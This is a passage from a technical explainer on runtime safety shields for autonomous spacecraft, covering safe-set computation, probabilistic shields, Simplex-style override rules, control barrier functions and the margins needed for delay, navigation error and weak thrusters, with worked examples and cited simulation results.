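At first, only Empty is marked dangerous. On the first pass, the algorithm marks Low because both actions could lead to Empty. On the second pass, taking images at Medium leads to Low, which is now dangerous, but charging still leads to Medium or High. Medium therefore stays in the safe set, with charging as its only permitted action. High stays with both actions. The algorithm stops because this pass marks no new states. A satellite at Low, like the car 20 m from the wall, is in the allowable set but not in the safe set.

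The result changes if the model includes eclipses. Suppose an eclipse could happen during any step, and lowers the battery by one level if the satellite is in charging mode and by two if it is taking images. Charging at Medium could now lead to Low, so the algorithm marks Medium. It then marks High, because either action could lead to a level it has already marked. No state is safe, so the shield can't permit any action.

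This is mostly a fault in the model, which allows one eclipse to follow another forever. Suppose instead that sunlit and eclipse steps alternate, and the state records which comes next. Suppose also that one sunlit step of charging takes the battery from Medium to High. The algorithm then keeps High in the safe set, and keeps Medium if the next step is sunlit. It still permits only charging, because taking images would leave too little energy for the eclipse. The designer would need to divide the battery charge into finer levels before the satellite could do any work.

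### Allowing a small risk

The algorithm above treats unlikely failures the same as likely ones, so it permits nothing if every action has some small chance of causing a failure. Könighofer and colleagues therefore describe shields that permit an action if the risk over a limited number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming that the satellite acts as safely as possible afterwards. The number of steps is limited because even a tiny risk at each step adds up to near certainty of failure over an unlimited time.

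The threshold doesn't cap the risk of the whole mission. The shield recalculates the risk at each step and ignores risks the satellite has already survived, so the primary controller can take a new risk each time. A controller that took a 5 per cent risk at each of 90 steps would have only about a 1 per cent chance of getting through all of them.

Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, compared three shields that use a 5 per cent threshold. The satellite must keep its battery at or above 20 per cent and its reaction wheels at or below 80 per cent of maximum speed. The researchers divided battery charge, wheel speed and rotation rate into 100 states. They estimated where each action leads by running 10,000 simulations for every combination of state and action.

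- The *one-step* shield permits an action if the chance of breaking a rule at the next step is below 5 per cent. The satellite may end up in a state with no good action left.
- The *two-step* shield also marks states with no acceptable action as unsafe, and repeats until it finds no more. This is the battery algorithm with a small risk allowed at each step.
- The *Q-optimal* shield calculates the lowest achievable risk over a longer period. It permits an action if that risk stays below 5 per cent after the action.

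The primary controller was a neural network trained to photograph at least five targets, alternating between two imaging modes. The table shows the results when the researchers trained it on the task alone and then added each shield. Each row covers 1,000 simulated missions of 90 three-minute steps.

| Shield | Completed the task | Broke a safety rule | Lost the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% |
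| One-step | 79.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Two-step | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Q-optimal | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

All three shields made a large difference, but the results are too close to rank them, since 0.2 and 0.6 per cent are only two and six missions. Reed and colleagues also tried networks trained with safety rules or under a shield, and the shielded satellites broke a rule in at most 1.2 per cent of missions. They suspect that the three designs behave alike because the 100-state model is too pessimistic. It records the wheels' overall speed but not their direction of spin, so the shield has to allow for turns that would speed them up further. When the researchers required zero risk, the shield never found a safe action.

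The guarantees also apply to the model, which averages over the satellite's possible orientations. A satellite in an unusually bad orientation could face a higher risk than the model gives for its state.

### Safe for two steps, but not for all time

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, tried to address the mismatch between the model and the satellite. They learned the satellite's behaviour from simulated data and gave each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. The range covers learning errors, random disturbances and differences between states in the same category. The shield then uses the worst-case probabilities within each range.

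The model had 51,450 states and 35 actions: pointing at the Sun, sending data, slowing the wheels and 32 choices of imaging target. Building it took 17 hours, but computing the shield took less than five minutes. The shield required the satellite to stay safe for the next two steps, each lasting up to a minute. The shield could guarantee this from 59.6 per cent of the states.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 satellites in random low Earth orbits, with a primary controller that chose actions at random. All 1,000 survived their ten orbits with the shield. Without it, every satellite failed well before the end, usually because it ran out of power.

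The algorithm found no safe action in any state when the satellite was required to stay safe for all time. The shield could guarantee safety for only two steps, but in simulation this was still enough for ten orbits under random commands. If 1,000 flights produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, and it could be higher for a controller that keeps choosing to take images than for one that chooses at random.

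A two-step guarantee is weaker than the usual one-step check, which relies on a fallback that works indefinitely. A satellite that is safe for two more steps may have no safe action on the third.

Reed and Lahijanian think the choice of state is the likely cause, since their model, like the earlier one, leaves out the direction in which the wheels are spinning. It also leaves out the time until the next eclipse. The four-level battery suggests that this could cause the same problem, because a shield without information about when an eclipse will end has to allow for an eclipse that never ends.

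Missing information does more harm here than it would for a car, because no single action keeps a satellite's battery level constant through an eclipse. A car can brake to a stop and wait indefinitely without using fuel, but a satellite's computer, heaters and radio use power even when it is idle, and outside torques keep speeding up its reaction wheels.

The closest equivalent is a cycle, much as a parking ellipse replaces stopping in orbit. The satellite uses energy in each eclipse and recovers it in sunlight. During an eclipse, it can stay in this cycle only if its stored energy $E$ will last until the Sun returns:

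$$E \ge E_{\min} + P\,t_{\text{dark}},$$

where $P$ is the power it uses in its most economical mode and $t_{\text{dark}}$ is the time left in the eclipse. With the 15 W load and 1 kJ minimum in McQuinn and colleagues' model, the satellite needs about 32.5 kJ at the start of a 35-minute eclipse and about 17 kJ halfway through. This reserve does the same job as a stopping distance. In sunlight, the satellite must still be able to reach 32.5 kJ before the next eclipse begins.

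The cycle can continue only if each sunlit period restores at least as much energy as the satellite uses in a whole orbit. A damaged solar panel could break that condition while the battery is still nearly full, so the shield needs to track incoming power as well as charge. Reaction wheels need a similar cycle that regularly removes the speed they gain. Data storage is easier, because the memory almost stops filling when the satellite stops taking images.

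## Deciding when and how the shield overrides a command

Once engineers have a fallback and a way to tell whether a state is in the safe set, the override rule itself is short. The shield runs it at every time step:

```
x      = estimated state
u      = command from the primary controller
x_next = state predicted after one time step under u

if fallback_works(x_next):
    apply u
else:
    apply the fallback's command for x
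```

If the safe set has a formula, `fallback_works` evaluates it. Otherwise it simulates the fallback. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives a loop for this:

```
fallback_works(x):
    repeat up to N times:
        if x is in the backup set:    answer yes
        if x breaks a constraint:     answer no
        x = state after one more step of the fallback
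    answer no
```

The function returns "no" unless the simulation reaches the backup set. Bastani points out that it can also return "no" if it runs out of time. A wrong "yes" could lead to the loss of the spacecraft, but a wrong "no" only reduces performance, because the shield then runs a fallback that it has already checked.

### Proving the rule safe

The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The fallback works from the state in which the shield takes over.
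2. At the end of each step, the spacecraft is in the state that the shield predicted.
3. If the fallback works from a state, it still works after the spacecraft has followed it for one step.
4. A spacecraft breaks no constraint in any state from which the fallback works, or on the way from one such state to the next.
5. The shield finishes every step on time, and the primary controller cannot bypass or corrupt it.

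Suppose the fallback works from the current state. If the shield passes the command, the spacecraft arrives in the predicted state (assumption 2), and the shield has already checked that the fallback works from there. If the shield rejects the command, it runs the fallback, which still works one step later (assumption 3). The shield does one or the other at every step (assumption 5). The fallback works at the start (assumption 1), so by induction it works at every later step, and the spacecraft never breaks a constraint (assumption 4).

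Assumption 1 fails if an operator turns the shield on too late for the inspector to stop. Assumption 2 is never exactly true in flight, so real shields need the margins described in the next section. Assumption 3 holds for a simulated fallback because the states that pass the simulation form an invariant set.

Bastani's proof has the same structure and assumes known dynamics and accurate sensors. He tested the rule on a simulated cart balancing a pole. The primary controller was a neural network trained to move the cart to the right in runs of 200 steps, and in runs of that length it kept the pole up even without a shield. When he extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the cart and pole were in unsafe states almost all the time without the shield. With the shield, every state was safe in both tests, although the cart didn't travel as far.

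### Simplex and predictive filters

The rule comes from factory software. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wanted to let companies upgrade control software without stopping production. The usual protection was to run copies of the program on several computers and take a majority vote. But upgrading only a minority of the copies has no effect, while upgrading the majority lets a bug in the new version control the plant.

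The Simplex architecture has a trusted safety unit and replaceable application units, which can reach the rest of the system only through the safety unit. The safety unit can also have a higher priority on the processor, so that a runaway program can't use up the safety unit's computing time. In a demonstration, audience members inserted whatever bugs they liked into software that was balancing a pendulum, and the pendulum stayed under control.

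Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that the safety unit can check whether the simple controller could recover from the state a command leads to, instead of judging whether the command is correct. A program can easily check that a list is in order, but it often can't tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary one can handle.

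Bastani's version, *model predictive shielding*, runs the recovery check in simulation during operation. This avoids computing in advance the safe set for every possible arrangement of obstacles. The fallback can include a neural network, since the simulation checks it.

A *predictive safety filter* plans a new fallback at every step. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the filter searches for a sequence of $N$ commands that satisfies every constraint and ends in a backup set. It chooses the qualifying sequence whose first command is closest to the primary controller's, applies that command, and then plans again.

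When the filter can't find a new full-length plan, it can follow the rest of the previous one, which still leads to the backup set. If the search fails $N$ times in a row, the system has reached the backup set and a simple controller takes over. This argument assumes a perfect model. For an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints and prove that the system stays safe with a chosen probability.

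In one simulation, a learning controller had to swing a pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. It succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion in total, and never exceeded the limit. The filter intervened less often as its model of the pendulum improved.

### Why checking the primary controller's path is not enough

A shield that simulates the primary controller for a few seconds and intervenes only if the predicted path breaks a constraint can act too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a three-state example. The system starts in a safe state, and the fallback would keep it there, but the primary controller moves it to a middle state. A check one step ahead permits this move because the middle state breaks no rule. From the middle state, however, both controllers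 lead to failure.

Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general. Miller and colleagues point out that a longer check would still miss the failure if the path to it from the middle state were longer too.

The inspector can fail in the same way. Suppose it is closing on the target at a steady 1 m/s, and the shield predicts its motion four seconds ahead. The shield predicts no violation until the inspector is 14 m from the target. The inspector then needs about 6.2 m to stop, so it stops 7.8 m from the target, more than 2 m inside the boundary. For a steady speed $v$, the shield would have to predict at least $v/2a$ seconds ahead, where $a$ is the deceleration the thrusters can guarantee. This is 6.2 seconds at 1 m/s and 10.7 seconds at the inspector's top speed of 1.73 m/s. The shield would also need the primary controller's commands in advance, which is impossible if the controller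 is a person.

Miller and colleagues prove that the check becomes safe if the shield checks whether the next state is in a *recoverable set*, which is a set of legal states that the fallback never leaves. The pseudocode uses the same rule. In some of their cruise-control tests, two lookahead methods broke the safety limit, although they report using a recoverable set, which should have prevented this. The violations therefore point to a problem with the set, the starting states or the software, and don't confirm the counterexample.

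### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

A switching shield either passes a command or replaces all of it. An optimising shield finds the permitted command closest to the one proposed. It uses a control barrier function $h$ and requires

$$\dot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0.$$

The function $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero and increases with $h$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. With $\gamma$ = 0.1 per second, a command may reduce $h$ by at most 10 per cent of its current value per second. This limit hardly restricts the primary controller far inside the safe set, but it prevents $h$ from falling at all at the boundary.

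In their 2023 inspection paper, Dunlap and colleagues write the shield's task as

$$\boldsymbol{u}_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{u}} \lVert \boldsymbol{u} - \boldsymbol{u}_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_i(\boldsymbol{x}, \boldsymbol{u}) + \alpha(h_i(\boldsymbol{x})) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i,$$

with each thrust between −1 N and 1 N. Here $\boldsymbol{u}_{\text{des}}$ is the primary controller's command and $\boldsymbol{u}_{\text{act}}$ is the one that the shield sends to the thrusters. This is a *quadratic program*, because the quantity to minimise is a squared distance and every constraint is linear in the thrust. Each constraint cuts away part of the cube of possible commands, and the solver finds the nearest point in what remains. An assessor should check that the software includes the thrust limits, which the formula in the 2021 docking paper leaves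 out. Without them, the solver could return a command that the thrusters can't carry out.

Take an inspector 20 m ahead of the target on the along-track axis, closing at 1 m/s, and suppose that separation is the only rule. It has 10 m of clearance, so the separation function from the stopping-distance section gives

$$h_1 = \sqrt{2 \times 0.0812 \times 10} - 1 \approx 0.27 \text{ m/s}.$$

As the inspector approaches, the square root falls at $0.0812 \times 1/1.27 \approx 0.064$ m/s². Braking at $b$ m/s² raises $h_1$ at the rate $b$, and orbital motion has no effect along this line of approach. With $\gamma$ = 0.1, the condition is

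$$b - 0.064 + 0.1 \times 0.27 \ge 0,$$

so the inspector must brake at 0.036 m/s² or more, which takes about 0.44 N. If the primary controller asks for 1 N towards the target and 0.3 N upward, the shield changes the first part to 0.44 N of braking and leaves the upward thrust alone.

At the boundary of the safe set, the required deceleration rises to 0.081 m/s², which takes 0.97 N of thrust. The thrusters can provide this, so a permitted command always exists when separation is the only constraint.

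The plain rule, "stay at least 10 m away", would not work in this program because its inequality would not contain thrust, the variable the solver chooses. Thrust changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so at that instant the clearance is shrinking at 1 m/s whatever the thrusters do.

The value of $\gamma$ determines how early the shield intervenes. In the same state, $\gamma$ = 0.01 would require 0.73 N of braking, while $\gamma$ = 1 would, for the moment, allow the full 1 N of thrust towards the target.

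### Four shields compared

In 2021, Dunlap and colleagues tested two switching shields and two optimising shields. One of each type used an explicit safe set (a formula), and the other used an implicit one (a simulated fallback). The spacecraft started 9.85 km from its target, and the primary controller tried to dock without accounting for the speed limits. All four shields kept the spacecraft within the limits. The table gives their average computation times over 100 simulations, as multiples of the fastest.

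| Safe set | Override | Computation time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Switching | 1.00 | Holds the spacecraft at the limit |
| Formula | Optimising | 3.25 | Intervenes gradually before the limit |
| Simulated fallback | Switching | 11.31 | Switches rapidly between controllers |
| Simulated fallback | Optimising | 13.33 | Looks the same as optimising with a formula |

Simulation accounts for most of the extra time. The optimising version also has to calculate how a small change in the current state would move each later point on the fallback's path.

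The simulations in this test covered only five seconds of the fallback. Braking from the 10 m/s speed limit takes two minutes, so five seconds is usually too short to show that the spacecraft can reach a parking ellipse. Five seconds was enough here because every allowable state was also safe. With other constraints, the shield would have to simulate much further ahead, which would widen the gap in computation time.

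Dunlap and colleagues recommend using a formula wherever engineers can find one. They prefer switching when computing power is scarce, but for real operations they prefer optimisation if the processor can run it, because optimisation interferes less and handles several constraints better.

A shield can also blend the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use

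$$\boldsymbol{u}_{\text{act}} = (1-\lambda)\,\boldsymbol{u}_{\text{des}} + \lambda\,\boldsymbol{u}_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)},$$

where $\boldsymbol{u}_b$ is the fallback's command and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the primary controller has almost full control. At the boundary, $\lambda$ is one and the fallback takes over completely. The shield still simulates the fallback to find $h$, but it doesn't need a solver or the calculation of how the fallback's path would change. The disadvantage is that one value of $\lambda$ scales the whole command. The inspector in the braking example would lose part of its harmless upward thrust as well.

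Singletary and colleagues tested their shield on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and g-force. The main fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The shield completed every test point, but the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. The shield's command had stayed within the limit, and the overshoot came from the delay between the command and the aircraft's response.

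### Rapid switching

Rapid switching between the primary controller and the fallback, or "chattering", can waste a lot of propellant. Suppose the inspector is 60 m ahead of the target and closing at 0.30 m/s, just under the speed limit of 0.32 m/s. The primary controller keeps commanding full thrust towards the target, and the fallback brakes at full thrust.

One more second of acceleration would take the inspector to 0.38 m/s, so the shield brakes it to 0.22 m/s. Accelerating from there would bring it back to only 0.30 m/s, so the shield allows the next command to accelerate, then has to brake again a second later. The thrusters fire at full power, reversing direction every second, and use up the 20 m/s fuel allowance in four minutes.

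An optimising shield with $\gamma$ = 0.1 would cut the forward thrust to about 0.02 N. The inspector would then slow down in step with the speed limit as it approached, using only about 0.1 m/s along its line of approach between 60 m and the 10 m boundary. Blending would also prevent the alternation. With $\beta$ = 50 seconds per metre, the two thrusts would cancel when the inspector was 0.014 m/s below the limit.

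Dunlap and colleagues' formula-based switching shield avoided chattering because its substitute command put the spacecraft exactly at the limit instead of braking as hard as possible. Designers can also have the shield return control to the primary controller only when the spacecraft is well inside the safe set. This slows the switching, but in the example it wouldn't save fuel if both controllers kept using full thrust. A latched fallback such as a parking ellipse would save fuel, because the inspector could coast while an operator found out what was wrong with the primary controller.

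### When no command satisfies every constraint

A quadratic program may have no solution if two constraints conflict, if a disturbance has pushed the spacecraft outside the safe set, or if the shield updates too slowly for its value of $\gamma$.

The inspector is again 20 m from the target and closing at 1 m/s, but now $\gamma$ = 1 and the shield updates once per second. The primary controller commands full thrust towards the target. The shield passes the first command unchanged and cuts the second to 0.60 N. After two seconds, the inspector is closing at 1.13 m/s with 7.85 m of clearance, and $h_1$ has fallen just below zero. The inequality now requires a deceleration of 0.086 m/s², more than the 0.083 m/s² that the thrusters can provide, so the solver finds no solution. With $\gamma$ = 0.1, $h_1$ would still be about 0.22 m/s.

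Full braking can still stop the inspector about 14 cm outside the boundary, because the formula reserves some thrust for orbital effects that are negligible on this path. The shield would therefore prevent the violation if it ran the braking fallback when the solver failed, but not if it passed on the primary controller's command. An assessor should check what the software sends to the thrusters when the solver returns an error.

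If constraints conflict, the shield needs an order of priority. An optimising shield can soften the less important constraints, as described earlier. Dunlap and colleagues' formula-based switching shield corrects each violated constraint in turn and evaluates the distance-dependent speed limit last so that it takes precedence.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem to predictive filters, one that always has a solution. It lets the planned path violate the constraints with a penalty and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. This helps after a small disturbance, but the spacecraft may break a constraint on the way back, so the method can't replace a fallback that still works.

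### One shield for five spacecraft, or five shields

Conflicts are more likely when several shielded spacecraft fly together. For example, when two inspectors approach the target in single file, the one in front has to brake to avoid the target, but braking brings it closer to the one behind. If the front inspector's shield assumes the other will keep coasting, it may find no acceptable command. A shield that controls both can make them brake together.

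Dunlap and colleagues compared separate shields with a central one in the five-inspector simulations mentioned earlier. Each separate shield received the other inspectors' positions and velocities, but not their upcoming thruster commands. The central shield computed all the commands together, so it had to solve for 15 thrusts at once, compared with three for each separate shield.

The researchers replaced any starting states that broke a constraint, then ran both arrangements for 500 seconds from each of the same 2,000 sets of starting states. A run failed if any inspector broke a constraint or if a solver found no permitted command.

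| Arrangement | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| One central shield | 100% |
| Separate shields | 90.95% |
| Separate shields, without the rule about other inspectors and the Sun | 100% |

All 181 failures came from the rule against pointing at another inspector with the Sun behind it, which can conflict with an inspector's other constraints. When it does, the other inspectors' separate shields don't detect that their inspectors need to move. The central shield accounts for all the constraints and can move the other inspectors out of the way.

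Removing the rule fixed the failures, but it also removed the protection. This is acceptable if the inspectors look only at the target. Dunlap and colleagues also suggest relaxing the rule only when necessary, or changing $\alpha$, but don't report testing either.

The primary controllers gave no thrust commands in these 2,000 runs, so the runs don't show how the shields perform when a controller keeps commanding thrust towards danger. In one longer simulation of each arrangement, the controllers commanded all five inspectors to move towards the target for 1,000 seconds and then outward past the edge of the work area for 2,000 seconds. Both arrangements satisfied every constraint in these simulations, so the separate shields' weakness appeared only when the researchers tried many starting states.

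A central shield also needs a reliable radio link to every inspector. If the link fails, each inspector needs a fallback that works without knowing the others' commands, such as moving to a parking ellipse reserved for it.

### Safe but stuck

A shield can also keep a spacecraft safe while preventing it from doing anything useful. Miller and colleagues show this with a small change to their three-state example. The fallback still fails from the middle state, but the primary controller can now return from there to the start. It could move back and forth safely forever, yet the shield always blocks the first move because the fallback wouldn't work from the middle state.

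A weak fallback makes the shield override more commands than necessary. If the inspector's only fallback were to turn off its thrusters and coast, the shield would forbid every head-on approach, even by a controller that always brakes in time. Bastani found the same effect when he removed the part of his fallback that brings the cart back to rest. The shield was still perfectly safe, but the cart hardly moved. A fallback that brakes, or a second fallback, would give the inspector more freedom without weakening the safety guarantee.

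Miller and colleagues instead train a neural network to decide when to switch, rewarding it for using the primary controller and penalising it heavily for breaking a constraint. In the cruise-control tests, the primary controller was in charge 54 to 72 per cent of the time with the learned switch, compared with 12 to 19 per cent under a shield that calculated the reachable states. In two more complex scenarios, the learned switch used the primary controller less than that shield did. It caused no violations in 100 randomised runs of each scenario, but the proof of safety applies only to an optimal switch, and training doesn't guarantee one. The network would also become part of the trusted core, which is meant to be simple enough to verify.

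An optimising shield can leave the inspector stuck even with a good fallback, because it picks the permitted command nearest to the requested one and does not plan a route. Suppose the primary controller steers straight for the far side of the target. The inspector stops at the keep-out sphere and slides around it until it meets the forbidden Sun cone. The shield now blocks motion inward and sideways, and the nearest permitted command may be almost no thrust. The inspector could reach its goal by going around the other way, but it would first have to move away from the goal, which the primary controller never commands.

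The shield shouldn't plan a new route itself, since that would make it much more complicated. It can report which constraint is blocking the command, so that a planner or an operator can choose another route. A simple timer can detect that the inspector is stuck by checking whether the shield has been overriding commands for several minutes while the inspector has barely moved. If neither the planner nor the operator responds, the shield can send the inspector to a parking ellipse so that it doesn't waste more fuel.

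## Adding margin for delay, navigation error and weak thrusters

The proof of the override rule assumes that the spacecraft ends each step in the state the shield predicted. In flight, this is never exactly true. The computer acts at intervals on slightly old measurements, the state is only an estimate, and the thrusters deliver roughly the force requested. Designers therefore set a limit for each error and shrink the safe set until the fallback works even if every error reaches its limit at once.

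A safety proof that assumes continuous time can fail if the shield acts only at intervals. Suppose the inspector is 20 m from the target and closing at just under 1.27 m/s, the highest speed from which it can still stop outside the 10 m boundary. A continuously acting shield would start braking almost immediately. A shield that checked only the present state, once per second, could accept this state and let the primary controller apply full thrust towards the target until the next check. By then, the inspector would be 8.7 m from the boundary and closing at 1.36 m/s, and full braking would stop it more than 2 m inside the boundary.

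The override rule avoids this by checking the state one step ahead. That works only if each command takes effect on time, so the rule needs a margin for late commands.

### Stopping distance with a delay

Let $T$ be the longest possible time between a sensor reading and the start of any braking based on it. This includes processing the reading, running the check, waiting for the next update and opening the thruster valves. In the worst case, the primary controller spends all of that time pushing towards the target. If it adds an acceleration $a_p$, and the thrusters then brake at $a_b$, an inspector closing at speed $v$ needs

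$$D = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}a_pT^2 + \frac{(v + a_pT)^2}{2a_b}.$$

The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay. The last is the usual stopping distance, but from the higher speed.

At 60 m from the target, the speed limit is 0.32 m/s and the inspector can stop in 0.64 m if it brakes at once. With a one-second delay, it travels 0.36 m and speeds up to 0.41 m/s before braking. It then needs another 1.02 m to stop, for a total of 1.4 m. If the shield updates once per second and a new command takes up to another second to reach the thrusters, $T$ is two seconds and the total distance rises to 2.3 m.

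These figures assume that the inspector approaches along one of its thrust axes. On a diagonal approach, thrusters on all three axes can push towards the target together, so $a_p$ can reach 0.144 m/s² instead of 0.083 m/s². A shield that keeps a record of the commands already on their way to the thrusters can use those instead of the worst case. This reduces the margin but adds that record to the trusted core.

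The thrusters that brake may also be weaker than the ones that push towards the target. If they deliver only half their force, $a_b$ falls from 0.081 to 0.039 m/s². This is slightly less than half because the allowance for orbital motion stays the same. The inspector then needs about 2.5 m to stop.

### The margin budget

Navigation errors add to this. If the inspector's navigation software is accurate to within 2 m in distance and 0.05 m/s in closing speed, the shield has to treat the inspector as 2 m closer and closing 0.05 m/s faster than estimated. Each row of the table adds one allowance to those above it.

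| Allowance | Total distance needed | Evidence for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking from 0.32 m/s | 0.64 m | Measured thrust and mass |
| One-second delay under full thrust towards the target | 1.4 m | Longest delay on the flight computer under its heaviest load |
| Half thrust when braking | 2.5 m | Thruster tests at the lowest tank pressure, and the number of failures to survive |
| 0.05 m/s error in speed | 3.1 m | Comparison with an independent reference, including degraded sensors |
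| 2 m error in distance | 5.1 m | The same comparison, repeated at each range and in poor lighting |

The 5.1 m fits easily within the inspector's 50 m of clearance, mainly because the speed limit is so low. If the inspector were closing at 2.85 m/s, the highest safe speed at 60 m if braking were the only limit, a one-second delay would carry it almost 6 m past the boundary. If the thrusters also produced only half their thrust, it would hit the target.

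The margin matters more near the boundary. With the whole budget, braking is a tighter constraint than the speed limit within about 4 m of the boundary instead of 30 cm, and the shield can't let the inspector hover closer than about 12.3 m from the target's centre. A docking spacecraft would need better navigation. Sensors are often more accurate at short range, so *Intent-aligned Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance via Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the navigation error depend on the distance to the target. A shield can also assume a smaller error at short range if tests support it.

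The same paper treats errors as random, with a bell-shaped distribution, and its method keeps the spacecraft outside a forbidden region with a chosen probability. An assessor should check whether a quoted error is a hard limit or a statistical one. An error with this distribution exceeds three standard deviations about 0.27 per cent of the time, or about once every six minutes with one independent estimate per second.

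A limit that is too large keeps the inspector slow and far away. If a limit is too small, spare margin elsewhere in the budget may cover the difference, but one fault can use up several allowances at once. For example, a failing sensor can make the estimate worse and lengthen the delay by giving the computer more work.

### Constraints for a computer that acts in steps

An optimising shield checks the limit on its control barrier function $h$ only once per time step. The command then stays the same while the spacecraft keeps moving, so a command that met the limit at one check may break it before the next. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare several ways to allow for this.

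One approach calculates how much the barrier condition could change during a time step and requires that much extra margin, which is roughly proportional to the length of the step. Another approach uses the greatest possible curvature of $h$, and its margin shrinks with the square of the step because the distance thrust can push a spacecraft off its coasting path also scales with the square of the time. For the inspector, full thrust can cause a deviation of at most about 4 cm in one second and 0.4 mm in a tenth of a second.

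The choice of method can decide whether a mission is possible. In one example, a spacecraft must keep an instrument at least 36 degrees from the Sun, and its computer updates ten times per second. For a spacecraft at rest, the curvature method widens the forbidden cone to about 37 degrees, while the best single-margin version of the other approach, which applies the same margin to all states, widens it to 90 degrees. Under the three most cautious methods, the simulated spacecraft eventually turned away from its target direction.

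If the calculation takes time, the shield must also ensure that the old command stays safe until the new one arrives and that the new command is still acceptable when it takes effect. In *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) simulated a spacecraft approaching its target, with a computation delay of 0.05 seconds. A shield with no margin for the delay briefly violated the barrier condition, although the spacecraft never left the safe set. A shield with the margin satisfied the condition throughout.

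They also tested a shield that calculates a new command only when the old one is about to become unsafe or differs too much from the primary controller's command. It kept the spacecraft safe with 142 calculations in two minutes, compared with 2,401 for a shield that recalculated every 0.05 seconds. But by their formula, the spacecraft's thrusters can support the necessary margin only for delays of up to about 0.057 seconds, so a slightly slower processor would invalidate the proof.

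A shield that simulates its fallback must simulate it as the computer will run it, because a fallback that works with continuous corrections may not work with one correction per second. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) therefore holds each fallback command constant until the next update.

### Disturbances and growing uncertainty

Forces missing from the model, such as a small leak, also push the spacecraft off the predicted path. The boxes of possible states that Abate and colleagues compute are one way to cover this. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, instead simulate a single fallback path and surround it with a tube that contains every path the disturbance could cause. After $\tau$ seconds, the radius of the tube is

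$$\delta(\tau) = \frac{\xi}{L}\left(e^{L\tau} - 1\right),$$

where $\xi$ is the largest disturbance and $L$ limits how quickly neighbouring paths can separate. The whole tube must satisfy the constraints and end inside the backup set. The shield adds smaller allowances for the gaps between simulated points and for the disturbance acting at that moment.

Lengthening the simulation enlarges the safe set at first, because the fallback has more time to reach the backup set. Eventually the tube becomes too wide to fit inside the backup set, and the safe set shrinks again. Some fallbacks avoid this by pulling neighbouring paths together, which stops the tube from growing.

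A leak that pushes on the inspector with about a thousandth of a newton accelerates it at 0.0001 m/s². Ignoring orbital effects, this moves the inspector about a millimetre during a five-second stop and about 12 m over the 500 seconds of the passive safety check. The second distance is more than the radius of the keep-out sphere.

van Wijk and colleagues tested their method on a simulated spacecraft that must not rotate faster than 1 rad/s. Under a disturbance of 0.1 rad/s², the standard method broke the limit several times and the robust method never did. However, the control torque can produce only 0.083 rad/s² about two of the three axes. A steady disturbance of the permitted size about either axis would overpower it, whatever the shield did. The simulated disturbance kept changing direction, so the result doesn't show that the spacecraft is safe under every disturbance within the stated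 limit. An assessor should always compare that limit with what the actuators can deliver.

Estimating the disturbance in flight can reduce the margin, because the shield then has to allow only for the error in the estimate. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the tube method in this way. Some shields have no margin for disturbances. Meinert and colleagues, for example, include an offset for the length of the time step but state that they add nothing for unknown disturbances.

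Navigation errors also grow when the sensors stop delivering measurements. Breeden, Zaccarian and Panagou (2024), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Sporadic Measurements and Dwell Time Constraints*, track the largest possible errors in position, $\rho_r$, and velocity, $\rho_v$, with

$$\dot\rho_r = \rho_v, \qquad \dot\rho_v = \ell_r\rho_r + \ell_v\rho_v + w.$$

Here $w$ is the largest acceleration missing from the model, and $\ell_r$ and $\ell_v$ describe how strongly the natural acceleration depends on position and velocity. A new measurement reduces both errors, while each thruster firing increases the velocity error. In their rendezvous simulation, they allow for an error of 5 per cent in each firing. With that allowance, a 1 m/s burn by the inspector would add 0.05 m/s of velocity error, as much as the entire speed error in the budget.

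The shield can guarantee safety only if its commands can increase the margin faster than uncertainty reduces it. In the rendezvous simulation, this holds for gaps of up to 390 seconds between measurements. For a satellite holding its position in a much higher orbit, where it has more room and disturbances act more slowly, the limit is about eight hours.

### Thrusters that are either on or off

The optimising shield in the previous section commanded 0.44 N of braking, but many thrusters can only be fully on or fully off. A 1 N thruster can give the same average force by firing for 0.44 seconds in every second. If it fires at the end of the second instead of the beginning, the inspector travels about 2 cm further.

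Valves also need time to open and close, which sets a minimum pulse length. If the shortest pulse lasts 0.05 seconds, the smallest possible change in the inspector's speed is about 4 mm/s. The inspector may therefore be left with 2 mm/s that it can't remove, so stopping ahead of the target can't rule out a slow drift back.

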